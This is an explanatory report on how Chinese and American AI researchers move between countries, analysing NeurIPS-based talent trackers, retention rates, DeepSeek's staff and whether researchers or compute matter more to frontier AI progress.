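# AI talent flows and the US–China AI competition

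## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often study in one country and work in another. Analysts call this movement a talent flow, and much of their attention goes to the flow from China to the United States. Many of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree at a Chinese university, and many of those now work for American companies and universities. Since about 2019, a number of think-tank analysts, journalists and officials have argued that where these researchers end up affects which of the two countries leads in AI. Some consider talent almost as important as access to the best chips, and a few consider it more important.

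### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes researchers, compute, data and money. Compute is the processing power, supplied by AI chips, that developers use to train, test and run models. In training, the chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre* that models like ChatGPT use thousands of chips running for weeks at a time. Spending has grown since then, and Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that US companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centers and the energy to run them. Researchers design the model, decide how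 to train it, and find methods that get more out of the same compute.

The United States has tried to keep one of these inputs from China through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese buyers. The controls can work because few places make either. By Scharre's figures, Taiwan produces 90 percent of the most advanced chips, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold 90 percent of the market for the equipment. If those three refuse to sell, a Chinese company can't buy the best chips and will struggle to make its own, which should hold back its training of the largest models. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the controls have so far raised China's costs and slowed it substantially, but they are not an absolute barrier.

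The United States gains by keeping chips from reaching China, but it has benefited from letting foreign researchers in. A rule meant to protect American know-how may send a researcher who has that know-how to a Chinese competitor.

Researchers are also harder to count than chips, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. Most studies use the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a selective annual machine learning conference. In 2019 it accepted 21.6 percent of submitted papers, and the think tank MacroPolo treated the researchers who wrote them as roughly the top 20 percent of the field. That is a generous reading of an acceptance rate, which applies to papers rather than people. The trackers nevertheless define a "top-tier researcher" as someone who has had a paper accepted at NeurIPS.

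MacroPolo's staff looked up each author on LinkedIn and on personal and university websites, which show a person's degrees more reliably than their nationality. They therefore defined a "Chinese-origin researcher" as someone whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their birthplace or nationality. In MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), Matt Sheehan, who did much of this work, pointed out that someone born in China who goes to college in the United States is counted as American unless the researchers can find out where that person went to high school. He expected this to make the Chinese share look slightly too low. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) still calls the first degree only "a rough proxy for country of origin".

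### How the argument arose

MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which former US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson founded in 2011. The institute says its purpose is to foster a US–China relationship that helps to maintain global order (Paulson Institute, 2020). That purpose gives it some reason to welcome the finding that Chinese researchers are good for America, though the finding came from public records that anyone could recheck.

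In early 2019 Joy Dantong Ma, MacroPolo's associate director, examined the 30 papers that NeurIPS had chosen for oral presentation in 2018, out of 4,800 submissions. Of their 113 authors, 60 percent worked or studied at American institutions, and many of them had come from abroad. Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) argued that, if Ma was right, the Trump administration's immigration policy might be hurting its effort to win the AI race. Ma's MacroPolo article, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, reported that China had increased its output of NeurIPS authors about tenfold in a decade but had failed to keep most of them. Ma disliked the race framing, and told MIT Technology Review, in *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, that it was "very unfortunate" that people saw a zero-sum game.

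On June 9, 2020, Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee released MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a larger study of the 2019 conference. The accompanying essay, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), stated in its subtitle that the US lead "is built on importing researchers". In the New York Times, Mozur and Metz's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* (2020) reported the tracker's results alongside the story of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google had assigned about a dozen researchers to it. At least five of them were Chinese nationals, according to a person familiar with the arrangement, and the Pentagon did not mind because the work involved no classified data. The article appeared as the administration was preparing to cancel the visas of some Chinese graduate students, so it also served as a warning about losing such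 talent.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense, took up the theme in its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, led the commission. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* described a competition for data, computing power and "the holy grail: the rare talent to make AI breakthroughs". Two years later, Scharre (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds*, listed the inputs as data, computing power, talent and institutions. Scharre uses "institutions" to mean the organizations that turn the other three into something useful, such as an army's procurement office.

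Chinese planners had held a version of the idea for longer. In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, Zwetsloot quotes a national education plan for 2010–2020, according to which the country's "future development and great rejuvenation" depend on talent and education.

MacroPolo updated its tracker in 2023 and closed in 2025, after eight years, when the Paulson Institute turned its research toward supporting its own programs. Sheehan went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and, with Sophie Zhuang, traced what had become of the Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Damien Ma, who had also worked at MacroPolo, became director of Carnegie China, the endowment's research center in Singapore. In September 2026, Ma and Binyi Yang published a third edition of the tracker there, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* It used the same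 conference and the same definition of origin, but a far larger sample. This continuity makes the editions comparable, but it also means that many of the best-known numbers come from one small group of people. Two articles that agree on the Chinese share may well be using the same data.

### Four premises

Authors seldom set the argument out in steps. Most versions need these four claims:

1. Progress at the frontier depends on a fairly small group of researchers.
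2. A large share of that group comes from China.
3. Their work strengthens the country where they do it.
4. Policy can change which country that is.

Companies behave as if a few people matter a great deal. When Mark Zuckerberg unveiled Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan (2025) report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 were immigrants and seven were Chinese by birth. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Mozur and Metz in 2020 that open-source technology is plentiful but people with the sort of stubborn long-term research agenda that changes a field are rare. But the trackers do not single out those people. NeurIPS accepted papers from 25,677 authors in 2025, and nobody has shown that their nationality mix matches that of the few dozen or few hundred people on whom a frontier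 model might depend. MacroPolo defended its approach by saying that NeurIPS authors are the cohort most likely to produce breakthroughs, which is a plausible assumption but still an assumption.

The claim about the Chinese share of top-tier researchers is the best documented of the four. That share was 29 percent in the 2019 sample and 57 percent in the 2025 sample.

A researcher's work does not obviously benefit the host country, because AI researchers have generally published what they find, and a paper written at Stanford is as easy to read in Beijing. Any benefit has to come in other ways, and in 2020 Sheehan pointed to researchers working in American labs, teaching American students and helping build American companies. Knowledge can also reach China through its recruitment programs or through espionage. Scharre grants this and still thinks that the United States "nets out in a massive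 way". It can also be unclear which country a researcher's work should be credited to. In his 2019 charts, Sheehan counted a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution, because Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States. That may be right if the company gets the benefit, but not if the benefit goes to Beijing and to colleagues who later leave to found Chinese start-ups.

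To illustrate the power of policy, MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if the United States revoked the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin researcher, and all of them went back to China, the US lead over China in top-tier researchers would shrink by two-thirds. The calculation measures how much is at stake, but it doesn't estimate how many people a real visa rule would move, since it assumes that all of them leave and go to China.

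### Three strengths of the conclusion

If all four claims are true, they support a modest conclusion, that talent matters and a government that drives researchers away is giving something up. None of them is about chips, so an author who says talent matters as much as chips also needs some measure of what each contributes. An author who calls talent decisive has to hold that the country with better researchers would win even if it were well behind on compute. Writers on the subject move fairly freely between these positions, sometimes within a page.

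The people who built the trackers mostly make the modest claim, that talent is one important input to AI among several. In 2020 MacroPolo called talent "one of the most important—and the most clearly quantifiable" of those inputs. Being easy to count is a reason to study talent, but it isn't evidence that talent matters more than the other inputs. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used a stronger phrase, "the indispensable input", though chips are indispensable too. Sheehan and Zhuang call talent "one of the strongest long-term advantages" of the United States, and list the country's edge in chips among the others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that international talent is "necessary for US AI dominance", but makes no stronger claim.

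Scharre also belongs here, although advocates of the stronger versions could easily borrow the list of four battlegrounds. On the podcast, Scharre called human talent "really essential" and said that without the hardware "China simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". In its summary of the book, Scharre's think tank calls institutions, rather than talent or hardware, "maybe the most critical".

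Outright claims that talent matters as much as chips are harder to find. Johnston and Zegart (2025) come close in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They studied the careers of the researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American competitors in January 2025, and found that more than half had trained entirely in China. They conclude that export controls and spending on compute are "necessary but insufficient". Strictly, this makes talent another requirement without saying how it compares with chips in importance, but they complain that US policy focuses on chips and neglects people.

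The strongest version of the argument has adherents, and NSCAI stated it most flatly. Its chapter *Technical Talent in Government* says the side with "the best, most diverse and tech-savvy talent" will win the AI competition, not the side with the best technology. But the chapter is about hiring at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which could not recruit enough people who understood software. It has little to do with who invents the next model. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics and to tighten export controls, which seems inconsistent with the claim that technology will not decide the competition.

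MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019 that among talent, data, capital and hardware, talent "has the greatest impact", because skilled people improve both algorithms and hardware. Sheehan made an equally strong claim in MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021), calling talent "the most important aspect of AI leadership". The phrase is an aside in a plea for immigration reform, and it is stronger than anything in the tracker that Sheehan had co-written nine months earlier. Clark made a narrower claim to the Times, that "the key ingredient in progress is people rather than algorithms", which leaves chips out of the comparison.

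Of the tracker's authors, Damien Ma and Yang come closest to the strong claim. They describe the contest over models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". But models are only one of five layers in their scheme, which comes from Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, and chips are another. An unsigned article, *The US-China AI Race Is a Talent Race* (2025), calls elite researchers "the decisive variable" and refers to "our" Global AI Talent Tracker. It appears at a web address that has also hosted MacroPolo's archive, but nothing shows that MacroPolo's staff wrote it.

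Brookings' 2026 commentary *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the core of the competition is "the cultural and structural conditions that produce leading technical talent", and explicitly not chips or subsidies. It recommends better mathematics teaching and more prestige for children who are good at mathematics, and calls immigration a "short-term workaround". So one can believe that talent decides the contest and still think that the movement of researchers between countries is secondary.

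Those who emphasize talent and those who emphasize compute each tend to feel that the other factor gets all the attention. Sheehan complained in 2019 that research talent is "often overlooked". *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay presented by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same complaint about compute. Kahl calls compute America's "most significant advantage". The AI Futures Project's forecasters also put compute first in *Why America Wins*, but they acknowledge that readers who ask about talent have "a fair concern".

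## Where do top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

Most of what is known about the Chinese share of top AI researchers comes from three counts of NeurIPS authors, at the 2019, 2022 and 2025 conferences. The United States employed five times as many of these authors as China in 2019, but China employed more than the United States in 2025. The number working in the United States almost certainly rose over those six years too, because the conference grew so much.

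### The three counts

For the first edition, MacroPolo randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and looked up the 675 people who wrote them. It also used a random sample for 2022. For the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 edition, Ma and Yang instead started with all 25,677 authors and kept the roughly 40 percent whose careers they could follow from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission platform, where researchers enter their own degrees and jobs. AI coding tools processed the profiles and people checked the results. The final sample was 10,280 researchers, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post.

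The table compares the three editions. Its 2022 column uses Carnegie's figures, except for the share of researchers with an American first degree, which comes from The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. The last row shows China's retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin researchers who now work in China.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
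| Sample | 675 authors, random | random, far smaller than in 2025 | 10,280 authors with full histories |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| China's retention rate | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Sheehan and Zhuang report that MacroPolo's own figures for 2022 had 42 percent working in the United States and 28 percent in China, compared with Carnegie's 46 and 27. The reason is unclear. The two may have treated American companies' laboratories in China differently, but this is a guess. Both sets of figures show the US share falling, but with different timing. On Carnegie's, it fell by 13 points in the three years to 2022 and 12 in the next three, while on MacroPolo's it fell by 17 and then 8.

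A "Version 3.0" of the tracker, on a website that has hosted MacroPolo's archive, puts the Chinese-origin share at 38 percent and the share staying in China at 11 percent. Both figures contradict Carnegie's study, so this version is best ignored.

### Training more and keeping more

China's share of the workforce can rise because more top researchers start out there or because more of them stay. The table is enough to separate the two. Multiplying the share of researchers who took their first degree in China by China's retention rate gives the share who trained there and stayed:

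- 2022: 46% × 57% ≈ 26%
- 2025: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

Those products are only about one percentage point below the actual shares working in China, which are 27.1 and 40.6 percent according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. People who earned their first degree elsewhere and now work in China account for the difference.

The share of researchers that China both produced and kept rose by 13 points from 2022 to 2025, because China produced a larger share of researchers and kept a larger proportion of them. Either change alone would have raised it by about six points, to about 32 percent. The two changes also contributed almost equally from 2019 to 2022, when either alone would have raised the share from 11 percent to about 17.

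American policy has little influence over the first of these changes. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with half a million in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The same article cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that nine of the ten universities that NeurIPS 2025 authors most often attended as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua University accounted for 4 percent of authors, and MIT, the leading American university, for 1 percent.

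Ma and Yang think visas and jobs both contributed to China's rise in retention. But researchers from other countries were also moving less. MacroPolo found that 42 percent of top-tier researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were staying in India. Some of the change in China may therefore have little to do with its dispute with the United States. China's rate of 69 percent is also still well below the American rate of 89 percent and South Korea's 77, though it has passed Europe's 60.

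### The largest workplace, with a net loss

Carnegie also reports each country's net flow, which is the number of researchers working there minus the number who took their first degree there. In the 2025 sample, it was +2,145 for the United States and −1,729 for China. A country can employ the most researchers and still have a negative net flow if it trains more than it employs.

A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about 5,900 of the 10,280 researchers took their first degree in China, and about 4,200 work there. About 1,800 of those with Chinese first degrees work abroad. All but around 100 of the researchers working in China took their first degree there. By contrast, about 1,400 researchers took their first degree in the United States, and about 3,500 work there. Allowing for the few US graduates who left, nearly two-thirds of the researchers in the United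 States must have taken their first degree abroad.

The study's most quoted number is the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described it as one researcher in China who "made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the US. But a student from Shanghai who went to college in California and then took a job back home also counts as US-origin, so fewer Americans may have moved to China than that wording suggests.

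Carnegie calls this ratio a balance of talent flows, but it compares where two groups of people are now, not how many moved in a given year. It also depends on the very small number of US-origin researchers in China. KrASIA cites the 2022 tracker's finding that 38 percent of top researchers at US institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, and by Carnegie's count that share has since risen by four percentage points. Combined with the ratios, those figures imply that US-origin researchers in China went from about four in every thousand of the sample to about five. In the small 2022 sample, that is a handful of people, so the ratio's drop from 46 to 30 could be partly chance.

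### The researchers already in America

None of the three editions tracks individual researchers over time, so a Chinese-origin researcher who leaves Stanford for Beijing is counted the same way as one who never left Beijing. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up partly fills this gap by tracking the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions.

Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of the 100 researchers still in the United States. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at the seven largest American technology firms, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Around 90 percent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a PhD have historically stayed, so this group stayed at about the usual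 rate despite a pandemic, a series of espionage prosecutions and long visa delays. Sheehan told KrASIA that the result was "honestly quite surprising".

Of the ten who left, five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and took a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. He returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and some American start-ups build their products on them. Counting every researcher equally substantially understates the loss from a departure like Yang's.

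Because the sample had only 100 people, the true figure for the whole group could easily be 80 or 93 percent. Many of the 100 were also young. *China AI Atlas*, a separate analysis of OpenReview profiles, groups researchers by the year they appear to have finished their PhDs. It finds that people who studied abroad tend to return only after some years, so recent graduates may not have decided yet whether to return. Its 2025 cohort has 1,480 people and its 2015 cohort has 164, which means any snapshot of the field now consists mostly of people early in their careers.

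The follow-up covers people who had already arrived in the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about those who might have come. In 2019, 56 percent of Chinese-origin researchers were at American institutions. That share was very roughly 37 percent in 2022 and 25 percent in 2025, as inferred from the later editions. Since few of those already there seem to have left, most of the decline probably comes from younger researchers who never went. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, similarly reports that the flow of AI researchers from all countries into the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, although more still arrive than leave.

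### How far to trust the numbers

NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. The acceptance rate rose only from 21.6 to 25.6 percent between the first two editions, so the "top tier" grew largely because the field did. The American share of these researchers fell, but the number working in the United States appears to have risen. Scaling up the 2019 sample gives at most 5,500 authors for the whole conference, of whom about 3,200 would have worked in the United States. If Carnegie's sample is representative, the figure for 2025 is about 8,800. On the same rough basis, the number working in China rose from about 600 to more than 10,000. The number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States roughly quadrupled, from around 900 to perhaps 3,700, even though a much smaller share of all Chinese-origin researchers worked there.

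Ma and Yang respond to the charge of dilution by arguing that NeurIPS authors are still the "Navy Seals" of the field, and that using the same conference each time allows like-for-like comparisons. This does make the editions easier to compare, but their sampling methods differ. The 2019 and 2022 editions selected authors at random, while the 2025 edition used whoever had a complete profile.

Sampling error matters mainly in the early editions. The 2019 sample had 675 people, so the estimate that 59 percent worked in the United States has a margin of error of about four points, and somewhat more in practice because co-authors often work at the same place. China's retention rate for that year is based on fewer than 200 people and has a margin of about seven points. Changes of 25 or 30 points are far too large to be sampling error.

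The margin of error for 2025 is only about one point, but a large sample can still be skewed. Six in ten authors are missing from the data, and researchers who fill in every line of an OpenReview profile may differ from those who don't. China leads the United States as a workplace by 6.4 points. The two countries would be level if the United States led by a little over four points among the missing authors. Missing data is less likely to explain the longer trend, because about 55 percent of the missing authors would have to work in the United States for the American share to have stayed at its 2022 level.

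Other counts offer some support for these findings. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) used the affiliations on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper to identify Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. The South China Morning Post reported that American institutions produced about 32 percent of the papers at another leading AI conference in 2026, while mainland China and Hong Kong together produced more than half. Hong Kong contributed 7.7 percentage points of that, so including or excluding it can change the result by more than the lead in Carnegie's study.

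The Economist found that 51 percent of NeurIPS 2025 authors started out in China, six points below Carnegie's figure. Both put the 2019 share at 29 percent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites the magazine's finding that nearly 70 percent of the Chinese graduates stayed, which matches Carnegie's retention rate. If both samples were large, the six-point gap is too wide to be chance, and it probably reflects how each team handled incomplete records. Both counts still show the share rising by more than 20 points from 2019 to 2025.

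Broader headcounts differ far more. Digital Science, a company that sells research data, finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. According to the AI Index, as quoted by Fortune, the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far". Including developers may explain much of the difference, because many people who build AI products never publish a paper.

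The 2019 data count doctoral students as working in the country where they study, and later editions use the same method. The top two workplaces in the 2025 ranking are Peking University and Tsinghua, followed by South Korea's KAIST. Google came first in 2022. The 2025 ranking probably depends on counting many graduate students. Some of the students now in Beijing will take jobs abroad, so the 69 percent retention rate includes people who will later leave.

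Another bias probably favors China, because the leading American companies publish little about how they build their best models, while several Chinese developers release both models and papers. KrASIA notes that a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025. An engineer doing comparable work at OpenAI might not appear in the sample.

The evidence on narrower groups is thin. MacroPolo looked separately at roughly the top 2 percent of researchers, and in 2022 far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. A smaller share of this group than of the top tier as a whole came from China, but according to MIT Technology Review (2024), that share rose from about 10 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2022, just behind the American 28 percent.

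Staff lists are a more direct measure of who builds frontier models than conference authorship. A leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, 凤凰网 reports, but The Economist found that only 15 percent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. About 42 percent of NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree in China, a narrower criterion than having any Chinese degree. Either OpenAI is unusual or NeurIPS authorship overstates the Chinese share at leading American labs, and two companies are too few to tell which.

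## Do researchers matter as much as chips?

Researchers and chips have no common unit, so economists compare them by asking how much more progress a lab would make with a little more of either, and how far one could make up for a shortage of the other.

### How researchers use compute

No lab has enough compute to try every idea at full size. Researchers choose which experiments to run, usually on small models first, and guess which results will hold in large ones. Good judgment saves compute, but the experiments still need chips, and some effects appear only near full scale.

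Researchers also find methods that get more from the same chips. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but used only 21 billion of them for each fragment of text. According to the company's summary, which Johnston and Zegart reprint, V2 outperformed DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model and cost 42.5 percent less to train. That saving is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many chips for training, so a lab with more chips gains more from it.

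Some know-how never gets written down, such as how to spot a training run that is going wrong, or which details of a published recipe matter. It spreads when people change jobs. People learn much of it by running large experiments, so a researcher who has never used a big cluster will have less of it.

Early computerized weather forecasting also depended on both researchers and computers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang 2025) describes how Britain's Met Office had the expertise but had to borrow computers until 1959, and made little progress in the three years before it got its own. Japanese researchers published quickly from 1950 despite slow machines and little money, but almost a dozen graduate students from the leading Tokyo group later emigrated to American universities. A shortage of compute can therefore lead to a shortage of talent, which makes it harder to tell which one held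 a country back.

### What more researchers would add

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs produces. A standard one for two inputs is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research progress, K is compute, L is research labor, and a is the weight on compute. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back progress. When σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless compute grows too.

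A hypothetical lab has 100 units of labor, 50 units of compute and a = 0.5. The table shows how much its output rises if σ is 2 (ρ = 0.5) and if σ is 0.2 (ρ = −4).

| | Easy substitutes (σ = 2) | Compute is the bottleneck (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more researchers | +5.8% | +0.5% |
| 10% more compute | +4.1% | +9.3% |

If the lab instead had 100 units of compute and 50 of labor, the figures in the right-hand column would swap, and 10 percent more researchers would add 9.3 percent. When σ is low, a lab gains more from adding whichever input is scarcer. The United States has far more compute than China, while China now employs more top-tier researchers. If σ is low, an extra researcher would probably do more for an American lab than for a Chinese one, and the talent argument would apply mostly to the United States.

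Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do their own research would run short of compute, but σ also matters here. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

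Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes computation and labor strong substitutes. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that labor's share of the cost fell. The other version, in which K is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are nearly useless without more large experiments.

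The results differ because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 10 times more. As the price rose, labs kept spending a growing share of their money on full-size experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't substitute for these experiments.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which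 moves it from substitutes to complements, though they call the result qualitatively similar. Both versions also treat all employees as interchangeable, so neither measures what an exceptional researcher is worth.

AI researchers once leaned toward talent. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a survey of more than 400 of them by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most did not see compute as their main constraint. But few of them were probably training frontier models, and spending on compute has grown enormously since, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest.

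### DeepSeek's staff and its chips

DeepSeek has become the main test case because it built strong models with fewer chips than its American rivals. Johnston and Zegart's first study covered 223 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, covering 356 authors of seven papers. They had affiliation data for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

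So a company can get close to the frontier with a staff that mostly trained in China, but experience abroad may still matter. The share with China-only careers was slightly higher a year earlier, at 55.2 percent, while the share who had ever had an American affiliation rose from 24 to 30 percent. The 80 people with an American affiliation were the most cited group in the Hoover Institution data. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had China-only careers.

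The affiliations come from OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, and some look wrong. The American institutions listed in the first study include a children's hospital, a cancer center and a fuel-cell manufacturer, which suggests that the catalog sometimes merges people who share a name. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although according to press profiles he studied and built his companies in Hangzhou. Mistakes like these mostly add foreign jobs that people never held, so the true China-only share may be higher. The author lists also include people who aren't researchers. Of the V3 paper's 197 authors, 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

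Studying one successful company can't show how much of its success came from its staff. Johnston and Zegart don't compare DeepSeek with firms that had similar staff but fewer chips, or similar chips but weaker staff. They do compare its authors' citations with those of the team behind OpenAI's o1 model. The median was 249 for all DeepSeek authors and 338 for the o1 team, and only DeepSeek's core team had a higher median than the o1 team. DeepSeek's median has since risen to 681, partly because other researchers cited the company's own papers.

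In a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which leaked that July, Liang attributes the gap with the United States to chips. He says 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting those needed for research. He even attributes the difference in talent to compute. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript, but the company did not answer their questions, and Fortune noted that Bloomberg had not verified it. DeepSeek has since planned a data center with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

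A founder raising money has a reason to blame a shortage that money can relieve. Some of Liang's other remarks fit the chip explanation less well. In the translation by Momentum Works, a research firm, he says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He also says half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed this up. But he expects the shortage of AI talent to be brief, because the industry can train large numbers of people in two or three years.

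### A large compute gap and a small model gap

The gap in compute is easier to see from outside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3 to 12 percent.

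Two sites can't represent two countries, but forecasts of chip production also favor the US. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. China's shortage of compute also affects what its researchers can try. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that Chinese labs use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while companies like OpenAI have plenty for exploring new designs, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

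Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best publicly available proprietary models. For each open model, it finds the date a proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, although export controls don't restrict what Amazon can buy.

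This is probably the best evidence for talent. If American developers have such an advantage in compute but lead by only three months, something is making up much of the difference, and skilled researchers are an obvious candidate. But the model gap may be larger than it looks. Raschka says labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so a single set of tests gives a misleading history of the gap. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang himself estimated the gap at 6 to 18 months.

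The compute gap may also be smaller than Huawei's sites suggest. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese frontier training still depends largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers access through partners abroad. Other developers may be using smuggled chips, the subject of a congressional hearing that Rosen attended in April (*AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, 2026).

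Chinese labs can also benefit from American work without hiring the people who did it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation could let a follower stay within a few months of the leader almost indefinitely. It doesn't explain V2's lower training cost, though, because developers can't learn from a model's answers how to build it cheaply. Published methods also help, and a lab that already knows an approach works can skip many failed experiments. But a lab needs capable people to do any of this. Lin also pointed out that scarce compute forces Chinese teams to optimize in ways they otherwise wouldn't, so some of what looks like superior talent may be a response to the shortage.

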